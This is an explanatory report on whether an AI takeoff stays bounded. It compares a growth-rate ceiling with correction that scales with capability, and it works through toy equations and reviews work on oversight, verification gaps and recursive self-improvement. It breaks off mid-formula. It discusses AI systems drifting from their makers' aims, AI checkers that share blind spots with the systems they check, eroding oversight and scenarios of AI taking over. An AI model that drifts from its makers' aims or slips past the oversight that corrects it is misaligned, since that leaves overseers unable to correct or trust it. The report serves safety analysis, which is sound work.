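# Speed of growth or strength of correction: what decides whether an AI takeoff stays bounded

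## How takeoff speed came to stand for safety

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, economists and philosophers have argued about whether a takeoff will happen, how long it would take, and whether people would still have a say in the outcome. The mechanism they usually consider is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Progress may speed up because each round starts with a better researcher.

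The worry is that the systems' aims will shift during a takeoff. Deviation is how far a system's behaviour or aims are from what its makers intended. Drift is new deviation that arises as developers change a system or make it more capable. Correction is any process, carried out by people or AI systems, that finds deviation and reduces it, such as retraining a model after testers catch it cheating. The correction delay is the time between a deviation arising and a correction taking effect. AI alignment is the field that tries to keep deviation small. Within it, the alignment burden is the effort needed to bring a model of a given capability to a fixed safety target, and scalable oversight covers methods by which weaker overseers, often with help from AI, supervise more capable systems.

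Speed here means the growth rate, g, which is the proportional increase of capability per year. Capability doubles every 0.69/g years, so it doubles every year at g = 0.69 and about every five weeks at g = 6.9. Capability has no agreed unit, so any figure for g depends on how capability is measured.

If AI systems improve quickly, perhaps by doing their own research, will they stay close to what their makers intended? One answer is that it depends on speed. On this view, there is a growth-rate ceiling above which deviation grows without limit or passes a stated tolerance. The other answer is that it depends on coupling, which is how much correction increases for each unit of capability growth. "Ceiling" and "coupling" are labels for these two claims, not for schools of thought. Much of the formal work on them consists of recent preprints whose parameters nobody has tested against real systems.

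### Two meanings of "bounded"

People who ask whether a takeoff will stay bounded may be asking whether capability or deviation will stay below some finite level. Either can stay bounded when the other does not.

Suppose each round of self-improvement doubles a system's capability and adds one unit of deviation, and a correction process then removes half of the accumulated deviation. Deviation settles at two units just before each correction and one unit just after, while capability grows without limit. Suppose a second system stopped growing more capable years ago, but its owner keeps retraining it for new customers. Each retraining adds one unit of deviation but no capability, and nobody corrects the deviation. After a hundred retrainings, it has reached a hundred units and is still rising.

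Bounded deviation can still be unacceptable, since the finite level may be well above what anyone would tolerate. Muehlhauser (2012) similarly distinguished an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", which could destroy everything people value, from a controlled one, which would benefit humanity enormously. Capability takes off in both cases, so a forecast of takeoff speed is a forecast about capability. It bears on safety only when combined with a premise about what people can do in the time they have, and that premise entered the debate gradually.

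### From Good to Christiano

Irving John Good was a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. He began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

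Good gave no rate or timescale in this passage, but he did set a condition. He wrote that the machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014, extract on Bookmate). Good was thus relying on the machine for at least some of the knowledge needed to control it, which puts him closer to the coupling claim than to any speed limit. He only implies that speed matters, in that people may get no second chance to build the first machine properly once machines design machines and people have fallen far behind.

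The focus on speed began with a blog debate in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts; "foom" is their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson restated Yudkowsky's argument as one about growth rates. In his account, a machine can rewrite its source code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts, so the machine's growth rate exceeds a human brain's and climbs as the machine gets smarter. The machine therefore eventually wins, however far behind it starts, and with a large enough advantage, within a few days a single computer could go from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

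Yudkowsky wrote that when an AI puts a large part of its ideas back into improving itself, the curve of its progress is either flat or "FOOM", depending on which side of a threshold it lies. He compared the process to a pile of uranium, where adding more uranium is enough to take the same reaction from subcritical to supercritical. He also contrasted hominid brains, which grew about fivefold over some five million years, with a successful AI, which might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He did not believe that any mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively.

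Hanson doubted that a small team could pull far ahead this way. He cited Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a group building computer tools to help it build better tools. The group produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but it had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, when it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as the few key ones Engelbart had.

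Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about why this mattered for safety. Hanson saw a danger in one competitor leaving all the others behind, because the rest of the world would then have to worry about how friendly that competitor was. He listed conditions that narrow the gap, including information leaks, shared standards and firms that need inputs from one another. Yudkowsky objected that his own term "unFriendly" referred to a system's final values and behaviour. A mind more powerful than every other could still be Friendly in that sense. In the terms above, Hanson was writing about the spread of capability and Yudkowsky about deviation.

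Yudkowsky also described a takeoff in which correction governs the pace. Programmers with strong insight build a mind that modifies itself only in ways that are provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic. The need for precision would slow such a system and the insight would speed it up, but it would not improve itself further until its goal system was verified well enough. In what he called the major nightmare scenario, by contrast, programmers with only partial insight build a fast but shallow mind that crosses the threshold and improves itself to superintelligence. Yudkowsky, who expected a faster takeoff than Hanson did, thus made an early form of the coupling claim in their debate.

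Bostrom's book gave the dispute a scale. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom modelled the speed with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system itself supplies optimization power in proportion to its intelligence, growth is exponential, and the ratio fixes g. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. Neither term describes what the system is aiming at, so the equation does not include deviation. The link to safety comes from a separate argument, which the 2019 post *Redefining Fast Takeoff* summarises. On this argument, a slow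 takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and solve the alignment problem, while a fast one would be particularly dangerous because nobody could react to what the AI does.

Later writers kept the same terms but defined them differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff over months fast and one over years slow, so a six-month takeoff is fast on their scale and moderate on Bostrom's. A report from the funder Open Philanthropy uses a starting point below human level. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

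Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, measured takeoff by the economy rather than the machine in his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the post back to Hanson, some of whose arguments Christiano revived. In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In continuous growth rates, that means four years at about 0.17 a year before the first year at 0.69. His basic reason is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an impact. He conceded that nuclear weapons are a large exception.

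He thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees, where a modest biological change produced an enormous difference in power. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will select their weaker AI systems for usefulness. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Christiano thought takeoff speed mattered for safety because it affects the conditions in which people would have to act. If weaker systems come first and matter, they will have transformed the world before the most powerful ones arrive, and governments and companies will be planning amid visible upheaval. In the view he opposed, life looks ordinary until one project is about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

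Calling a takeoff "slow" because it has no sudden jump is misleading, since it can still be fast. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, separates three questions: whether capability jumps suddenly around human level, whether a feedback loop later makes growth explosive, and how fast the economy grows afterwards. On its reading, Yudkowsky expects both a jump and an explosion. Christiano expects the explosion without the jump, with each complete doubling of the economy taking about a year. Hanson expects neither, yet the economy in his forecast doubles every few weeks or months. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely for AGI than the very low base rate for all technologies, though it treats the question as open. *Continuing the takeoffs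 debate* points out that even Christiano's continuous takeoff is so much faster than any mainstream view that settling the dispute would change relatively little in safety work.

### What the extra time is for

The case for a slow takeoff now rests on a few human activities, including noticing problems, that do not automatically speed up with AI progress. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too late to inform decisions. They want analysts to follow indicators in real time, above all a measure of how much AI systems are speeding up AI research.

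A slow takeoff is considered safer partly because it leaves time to correct mistakes. According to CeSIA's AI safety textbook, developers who find a fault in their safety methods can adjust them before AI becomes much more powerful, and different actors and institutions have time to coordinate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that human institutions work much more slowly than an intelligence explosion would require, and that by default there would be no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

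A slower takeoff gives people more time, but they may not use it well. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* speculates that a project that plainly threatens a sudden takeoff may provoke people into stopping it, while slowly growing capabilities tempt researchers to take each small step without reassessing the risks. The same post acknowledges that a slow takeoff lets people experiment on weaker systems before any of them can cause a catastrophe. But if the dangers of a vastly superhuman system differ from those of one with, say, twice human capability, years of practice on the weaker systems may teach people little about the stronger ones.

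Someone can also favor a slow takeoff but oppose slowing AI development today, if they accept two claims in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. The paper agrees that a longer wait followed by an equally gradual takeoff would be safer. But it holds that a gradual takeoff is more likely if powerful AI arrives soon, and that today's leading companies may be better able to coordinate on safety than whoever would replace them if they slowed down.

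### Measuring takeoff in work instead of years

In all of these arguments, calendar time stands in for the work towards alignment that people can do in it. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, which grew out of discussions at a 2019 summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes defining the speed of a takeoff as the amount of this work that humanity can do between human-level and superintelligent AI.

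The post's main example is a takeoff that lasts only days. In this scenario, the first human-level AI consists of simulated people in virtual environments, created by a method that fully preserves their alignment with the rest of humanity. Simulated people can run faster than biological ones, so humanity as a whole thinks and works faster. If they ran a thousand times faster, three days would give each of them about eight years of working time. The post calls this a "fully controlled takeoff" even though outsiders would see it pass in less than a week. It also gives a less science-fictional example, in which automated programming and reusable code make every computer scientist a hundred times as effective as today.

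The proposal has a simple mathematical form. Let w(t) be the alignment work done per year at time t, and T the length of the takeoff in years. The quantity of interest is

W = ∫₀ᵀ w(t) dt

If capability grows at a steady rate g until it has multiplied by R, the takeoff lasts T = ln(R)/g years. With a constant workforce, the total work done in that time is W = w₀ ln(R)/g, where w₀ is the work done per year at the start. If the work done per year rises in proportion to capability, because AI systems do more and more of it, the total is W = w₀(R − 1)/g. For a thousandfold rise in capability, the second total is about 145 times the first. But doubling the growth rate still halves the total in both cases, because g is in the denominator of both formulas. Speed would stop affecting the total only if the work done per year also rose in proportion to g, which is a demanding condition in the real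 world. It holds in the example of the simulated people, where a faster simulation speeds up alignment research and capability research by the same factor.

The example also assumes a method that fully preserves alignment, which is the hardest part. Such a method produces no drift, so the extra years of work would have little to correct. The example does show that a short takeoff is not uncontrolled by definition. The case of the hundredfold programmers doesn't rely on this assumption about alignment, but they would presumably write code for capability research too, and the post leaves open whether capability or safety research would gain more.

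One commenter accepted the post's aim but argued that W is not a useful measure. The commenter said that the work available is impossible to forecast, because people in a crisis surprise themselves with what they can organise, as wartime production in the 1940s showed. The work needed is also unknown, since nobody can say how much effort successful alignment takes. The commenter concluded that it is more sensible to want more clock time, and perhaps more time in crisis mode. This is a good objection to using W as a policy target today, but a weaker defence of calendar time. Calendar time is easy to measure, but three years are enough only if the work done in them meets the need, and both of those quantities are still unknown. The post described its suggested measures, such as the number of AI safety papers published during the takeoff, as anecdotal.

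### The two claims at full strength

The strongest case for the ceiling claim starts from the steps of correction that do not get faster as AI improves. Someone has to notice a fault, tests have to run, and companies or governments have to agree on what to do. If those steps take six months and capability doubles every month, the fix is applied to a system 64 times as capable as the one that showed the fault. Fast enough growth must push the deviation past any tolerance during that delay, however skilled the people correcting it are. Forethought's remark about trial and error comes close to this argument, as does Bostrom's reason for fearing a fast takeoff. The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI development rest on similar reasoning.

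According to the coupling claim, capability and correction can both accelerate. No growth rate is too fast in itself if gains in capability bring enough additional correction, but even a slow takeoff eventually goes wrong if those gains bring too little. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* comes closest to stating this view plainly. Similar ideas appear in Yudkowsky's self-verifying AI, Good's docile machine, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's later picture of two feedback loops, one for capability and one for safety.

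Hardly anyone thinks speed alone decides whether a takeoff stays bounded. Yudkowsky expected an extremely fast takeoff but still thought a Friendly outcome was possible if programmers understood what they were building. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* grants that in many scenarios calendar time tracks people's ability to influence the outcome. People still disagree about which steps of correction speed up as AI systems improve, and by how much.

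## One model that contains both claims

The ceiling claim and the coupling claim disagree about how correction responds to growth, and one short equation can express both. The equation is an illustration made for this report, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from measurements.

de/dt = g(δ + μe) − (k + κg)e

The left side is the change in deviation, e, per year. The term g(δ + μe) is drift, which in this model arises only while capability grows. Because g is a continuous rate, a unit of growth is a 2.7-fold rise in capability. Each unit adds a fixed amount of new deviation, δ, plus μ times the deviation already present. This amplification might happen when a slightly misaligned system helps train its successor and passes on a larger version of its own fault.

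The term (k + κg)e represents correction. The constant k is the rate of correction that runs on calendar time, such as audits by human staff or negotiations between companies. If k were 1 per year and nothing else affected the deviation, it would shrink by about 63 per cent in a year. The constant κ is the coupling, the extra correction that comes with each unit of growth. It would be high if each new model wrote much better tests for the next one, or if developers repaired a fixed share of the deviation at every step of growth, however quickly the steps came.

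Deviation stops changing when drift and correction are equal, which happens at

e* = gδ / (k + (κ − μ)g)

as long as the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, deviation grows without limit.

Without coupling, the denominator is k − μg, which is positive only if the growth rate g is below k/μ. This ceiling exists because amplification speeds up with growth while correction does not. If the coupling κ is positive but smaller than μ, the ceiling rises to k/(μ − κ). Once κ reaches μ, correction keeps up with amplification at any growth rate, and the ceiling disappears. People who hold the ceiling claim are therefore assuming that κ is smaller than μ, while people who think no growth rate is too fast in itself are assuming that κ is at least as large as μ.

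### Working the numbers

Let μ = 1, δ = 0.1 and k = 1 per year. With no coupling, the ceiling is g = 1, or a doubling of capability about every eight months. Deviation settles at 0.1 if g is 0.5 and at 0.9 if g is 0.9, so an 80% increase in the growth rate multiplies the deviation by nine. At g = 1, deviation never settles. A developer just below the ceiling would have little room for error in estimating k or μ.

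If κ = 0.8, the ceiling rises to g = 5, a doubling about every seven weeks. A given increase in coupling raises the ceiling more as coupling approaches μ. For example, going from 0.8 to 0.9 would double the ceiling again.

With κ = 1.2, there is no ceiling on g. Deviation settles at 0.25 when g is 5 and at 0.4 when g is 20, and it approaches 0.5 as g grows. That limit is δ/(κ − μ), so it depends on new drift and on how far coupling exceeds amplification, but not on calendar-time correction. In the borderline case, κ = 1, deviation still settles at every growth rate, but the level rises in proportion to g, reaching 10 at g = 100.

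A deviation of 0.5 may be more than anyone would accept. Suppose people can tolerate at most 0.3. With κ = 1.2, deviation settles at exactly 0.3 when g is 7.5, a doubling about every five weeks, and it settles higher if growth is faster. Growth therefore has a ceiling again, even though deviation is bounded at every growth rate. To remove this ceiling for a tolerance E, the coupling κ must be at least μ + δ/E, which is 1.33 in this example and would be 2 if people could tolerate only 0.1.

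| Coupling κ | Deviation grows without limit | Deviation settles above 0.3, or never settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at g = 1 or more | above g = 0.75 |
| 0.8 | at g = 5 or more | above g = 1.9 |
| 1.0 | never | above g = 3 |
| 1.2 | never | above g = 7.5 |
| 1.4 | never | never |

The coupling claim is usually a claim about safety, so it needs the stricter condition in the right-hand column. Correction must outpace amplification by a margin that depends on how much new drift each unit of growth brings and how much deviation people will tolerate.

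The equation also assumes that correction is immediate, is equally strong at any level of deviation, and takes no more resources for a more capable system. In practice, correction may arrive late or weaken as deviation grows, and the resources it takes may grow as a power of model size, as in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026). Any of these could make deviation grow without limit at growth rates that look safe in this equation.

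### Speed per unit of capability

Dividing the equation by g gives the change in deviation per unit of capability gained instead of per year. If x is the natural logarithm of capability, then

de/dx = δ + μe − (k/g + κ)e

Speed now appears only in k/g, the amount of calendar-time correction per unit of growth. If k = 1, this amount is 1 at a growth rate of 1 and 0.1 at a growth rate of 10. If k were zero, a decade-long takeoff and a week-long one would reach the same capability with the same deviation.

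The benefit of slowing down therefore depends on how much of the correction still proceeds in calendar time. With κ = 1.2, halving the growth rate from 2 to 1 lowers the eventual deviation by 42 per cent, from 0.14 to 0.08. Halving it from 20 to 10 lowers the deviation by only 17 per cent, from 0.4 to 0.33, because calendar-time correction contributes little at either speed. With weak coupling, the same slowdown could determine whether the deviation settles at all.

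These levels describe where deviation ends up if growth continues indefinitely, but a takeoff has an end. With κ = 0.8 and no initial deviation, a thousandfold rise in capability at g = 4, below the ceiling, takes 21 months and ends with a deviation of 0.58. At g = 6, above the ceiling, it takes 14 months and ends at 0.78. Deviation does not jump abruptly at the ceiling here. Both takeoffs exceed a tolerance of 0.3, even the one below the ceiling, because its deviation was rising toward 2.

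In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes a similar split between calendar time and capability in models of catastrophic risk. "State hazard" comes from running AI at its present level of capability, so it accumulates month by month. "Step hazard" comes from training something more capable, so it accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

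The case for slowing down in Gan's models comes from safety research, which builds a stock of knowledge that reduces all later hazard. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that slower capability research gives this knowledge more time to accumulate before each capability level arrives. The ratio k/g represents this effect in the minimal model. To quantify the part that depends on calendar time, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that safety research adds 0.086 units of knowledge a month at the usual share of effort, so a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 per cent of its original value. The model allows this yield to vary with capability, which would be a form of coupling, but its numerical scenario holds the yield constant.

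Gan's state hazard also suggests that deviation can arise without any growth in capability, as in the earlier example of repeated retraining. The minimal model leaves this out. Suppose this adds 0.6 units of deviation a year, with κ = 1.2 and the other numbers as before. Deviation then settles at 0.6 with no growth, at 0.55 when g is 5, and close to 0.5 at very high growth rates. Faster growth lowers deviation in this example because it adds correction faster than it adds drift.

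Economists have made the same kind of argument about technology in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster development shortens the time a civilisation spends at each dangerous level of technology, and that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. They make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk. In the 2025 version, they conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. This result applies to AI takeoff only if correction responds strongly enough to growth, which is disputed. In the minimal model, faster growth lowers the eventual deviation only if κ exceeds μ.

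### Alignment as maintenance

Published models of the contest between drift and correction take different forms, and the choice of form affects what they can say about speed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat alignment as something people have to keep maintaining. They measure it on a scale from 0 to 1, written τ, and let it change according to

dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − τηΔm

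Here T is the human time that goes into steering and checking AI systems. The "measurability gap", Δm, is the share of tasks that AI can do cost-effectively minus the share whose results people can afford to verify. The equation counts the gap only when it is positive. The constant η sets how quickly alignment decays for a given gap. With T and Δm constant, alignment settles at

τ* = T / (T + ηΔm)

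If η is 1 and the gap is 0.4, then T = 0.1 gives an alignment of 0.2 and T = 0.5 gives 0.56. If oversight and drift pressure both double, the alignment level stays the same and the system reaches it in half the time. In this form, faster growth does no lasting harm if oversight grows equally fast. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reaches a similar ratio for a different problem, in which an AI system tries to follow changing human values. The system's eventual lag depends only on how fast the values change relative to how fast the system learns, so doubling both speeds leaves the lag unchanged.

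Catalini and colleagues' model can't produce a runaway deviation, because alignment cannot fall below zero. The gap between what AI can do and what people can verify is also limited. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, but once it can do all of them, the gap can widen only if people become able to verify less. If people's ability to verify and the time they spend on it stay fixed, faster growth in computing power brings alignment down to the same level, but sooner.

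Speed matters again if people have to respond during the takeoff. In one path that Catalini and colleagues plot, institutions increase oversight only once the gap reaches 0.4, and alignment then moves back towards the path of a society that always had high oversight. The increase is immediate in their illustration. If hiring and training experts took three years, the gap would keep widening during those years, and by more if AI were improving faster.

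They also expect oversight to erode by default. People learn to check work by doing it, so as AI takes over routine work, fewer people gain that experience and verification becomes more expensive. Simulated practice could replace the lost experience, but only if someone invests in it. In the minimal model, this erosion would lower κ. If κ were −0.5, the ceiling would fall from 1 to 0.67, so automation could make a previously safe growth rate too fast.

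Catalini and colleagues also don't think firms can just have AI do the checking. An AI checker that shares the blind spots of the system it checks would appear to close the gap while making alignment decay faster. Suppose AI checkers narrow the measured gap from 0.5 to 0.1 but raise η from 1 to 10. With T = 0.5, alignment drops from 0.5 to 0.33. Whether AI checking helps or hurts depends on how much it raises η, and Catalini and colleagues assume the increase is large without estimating it.

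Harm can grow even if alignment stays constant. Catalini and colleagues multiply misalignment, 1 − τ, by the share of AI work that nobody can reliably verify and by the total amount of AI work. If alignment (τ) is 0.8 and half the work is unverified, a tenth of all AI work goes towards things people didn't want. At those values, doubling the amount of AI work doubles the misdirected amount. The researchers propose capping the amount of AI work according to how well people can verify it, which would limit the scale of deployment but not the growth rate of capability.

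### Correction that scales with pressure

Armando Sori, an independent researcher, states the coupling claim as a law. Sori (2026), in *Alignment as a Dynamical System Under Incomplete Constraint Representation*, defines alignment as the probability that a system stays within an acceptable region of states. It changes according to

dA/dt = C − πε(1 − γ) − Λ − Φ

C is correction capacity and π is optimization pressure, meaning how hard the system pushes towards its objective. ε is the share of constraints on what it should do that the system misjudges, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how well feedback reveals those mistakes. Λ stands for irreversible losses and Φ for changes in what counts as acceptable.

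Under Sori's "Correction Scaling Law", alignment does not decline if and only if C is at least πε(1 − γ) + Λ + Φ. This condition is just dA/dt ≥ 0 with the terms rearranged, so the proof is correct but adds no evidence that real systems behave this way. A companion result, that more pressure makes alignment decay faster, assumes that correction does not depend on pressure, and so leaves out the coupling that would prevent the decay.

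The equation is more useful for showing how to reduce the coupling a system needs. Each unit of pressure requires ε(1 − γ) of extra correction. If the system misjudges a tenth of its constraints (ε = 0.1) and feedback reveals half of the errors (γ = 0.5), this is 0.05. Raising γ to 0.9 reduces it to 0.01, so better feedback can partly replace stronger correction. But the equation is a poor guide to where alignment ends up, because it doesn't slow the change in alignment near its limits, and a constant surplus of correction would eventually push a probability above 1.

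Sori also ran a small pilot in which one language model answered 40 prompts under each of four conditions, for 160 answers. The baseline prompts applied little pressure. In the other three conditions, the prompts pushed for confident, complete answers. One of these included no correction, one added a brief self-review, and one told the model to identify constraints and then revise, abstain or ask for clarification. A separate AI grader scored each answer for capability and alignment.

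| Condition | Capability | Alignment | Capability minus alignment | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 0.882 | 0.905 | −0.023 | 5.0% |
| High pressure, no correction | 0.914 | 0.901 | 0.013 | 7.5% |
| High pressure, brief review | 0.895 | 0.901 | −0.005 | 7.5% |
| High pressure, strong correction | 0.897 | 0.901 | −0.004 | 7.5% |

Sori reads these figures as preliminary support for the theory, since the gap between capability and alignment widened under pressure and narrowed with correction. But alignment barely changed and was 0.901 in all three high-pressure conditions, so correction narrowed the gap only by lowering the capability score. The difference in violations was one prompt out of 40. The pilot also varied prompt wording rather than model capability, so it provides little evidence about what happens as systems become more capable. Sori calls it a directional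 pilot and notes that correction did not reduce violations. The project's web page, *AI answers through an obstacle course*, describes the manuscripts as early research papers, not peer-reviewed benchmark claims.

### Comparing two growth rates

The coupling claim can also take the form of a race between capability and control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a gap between the consequential capabilities of AI systems and society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them:

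G = C_AI − C_control

If capability rises faster than control, the gap between them widens. Sienicki and Sienicki write that this follows mathematically from how they set up the comparison and is "not evidence that capabilities are actually outpacing control". No agreed scale exists for either quantity, let alone one that covers both.

Without a set scale, whether the gap widens can depend on how it is measured. Suppose capability is 100 and control is 80, and both double. The difference grows from 20 to 40, but the ratio stays the same, and so does the gap on a logarithmic scale. Catalini and colleagues' steady state would also stay the same if oversight and drift pressure both doubled. Anyone who says control is falling behind therefore has to specify whether they mean in absolute or proportional terms.

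A widening gap may not be dangerous if existing safeguards have spare capacity, while even a constant or narrowing gap may be dangerous if control was inadequate to begin with. Sienicki and Sienicki allow a firmer conclusion only under added assumptions. If the gap starts below a justified safety boundary and never widens, and the boundary doesn't move, the gap stays below it. They give no value for that boundary. Their inequality therefore has the same weakness as simply requiring κ to exceed μ, because comparing rates leaves out how much deviation people can tolerate.

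### Telling a ceiling from coupling

Testing either claim would require measuring drift and correction per unit of capability. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring self-improving AI systems, proposes a ratio of the quality gained since the start to the drift accumulated over the same period. The inverse of this ratio, drift per unit of improvement, is only a rough measurable counterpart of δ, because accumulated drift also includes amplification and reflects any correction along the way.

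Measurements at a single growth rate could not show whether deviation would stay bounded at a faster one. Suppose two laboratories both have μ = 1 and δ = 0.1, but the first has k = 1 and κ = 0.8, while the second has k = 1.8 and no coupling (κ = 0). At g = 1, deviation settles at 0.125 in both, and an auditor would find them equally safe. If growth then doubles to g = 2, deviation settles at 0.33 in the first laboratory and grows without limit in the second.

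To tell them apart in advance, the auditor would have to see how correction changes with the speed of growth while the methods of correction stay the same. That is hard because developers keep changing their methods. Gan reports an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that current AI models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research over the past few years. If he is right, coupling is positive, but it may still be too small. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so regulators would have to write their rules before finding out.

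## What makes capability growth run away or level off

The minimal model treats the growth rate g as a fixed number, but recursive self-improvement can change it. The usual starting point is the equation

dA/dt = aA^p

where A is capability, a sets the initial pace, and p measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = aA^(p−1). If p is above 1, g rises as capability rises. If p is exactly 1, g never changes, and if p is below 1, g falls.

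Suppose capability starts at 1 and a is 0.5 per year, so g starts at 0.5 for any p. With p = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2). Capability reaches 2 after a year, 4 after 18 months and 8 after 21 months, and passes every finite level before the end of the second year. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. With p = 1, growth is exponential and capability doubles every 17 months indefinitely. With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 20 months, the second 28 and the third 40.

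| p | Capability after 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite | | |

After two years, someone watching capability could hardly tell p = 0.9 from p = 1.1, although p = 0.9 leads to steadily slowing growth and p = 1.1 to a singularity in year 20. The table also shows that when p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but capability doesn't level off. A plateau requires some upper limit that the equation leaves out.

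### Where p comes from

Many recent models build on a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model, the speed of progress is proportional to L^λ A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, p equals 1 − β, so growth slows.

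If AI systems do the research, L grows too. Let A be efficiency, the amount of research AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. If computing power stays the same, L rises in proportion to A, and p becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is larger than β. For example, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 give p = 1.2, while swapping the two values gives p = 0.8.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that machines designing machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, though Good was certain they would. Even if AI systems do all the research, the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the systems improve, or the research may run short of another input, such as data or computing power for experiments.

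### Generation time

The equation treats self-improvement as continuous, but each new system has to go through design, training and testing before it can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

Suppose each generation takes six months and adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over two years, and six months after that it passes three million. If capability instead grew continuously at the same rate, it would become infinite after six months. With separate generations it is finite on every date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if generations get shorter, as long as their length never falls below some fixed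 minimum.

According to Ord's theorem, capability diverges at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers, which doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If generation times shrink more slowly, their total may be infinite. This happens when the nth generation takes 1/n years, and capability then does not diverge at a finite date, however much each generation adds.

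But whether a loop reaches a singularity is a poor measure of how fast its growth will feel. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n units of capability. This loop meets both of Ord's conditions, but its singularity is about a century away, and capability rises by only about 70 units in the first fifty years. The loop with fixed six-month generations never reaches a singularity, yet it adds more than three million units in thirty months.

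Ord doubts that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new chip-making technology takes decades. He thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Growth would start out exponential at a pace set by human researchers, then speed up as AI shortened the generations. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much faster pace. Eventually it would level off as it approached a limit on hardware, algorithms, data or intelligence itself. That limit could be well below what an ideal reasoner could achieve.

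The fast exponential phase matters most for the choice between ceiling and coupling. If each generation doubles capability and takes at least a month, g settles at about 8.3 per year, which is finite but above the ceiling of 5 in the earlier example with κ = 0.8. So ruling out a singularity doesn't show that correction can keep up.

### Feedback against rising difficulty

In the simple equation p never changes, but a real research loop could speed up for a while and then slow down. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a ratio like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

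R = (feedback gain × share that gets through) / rise in difficulty

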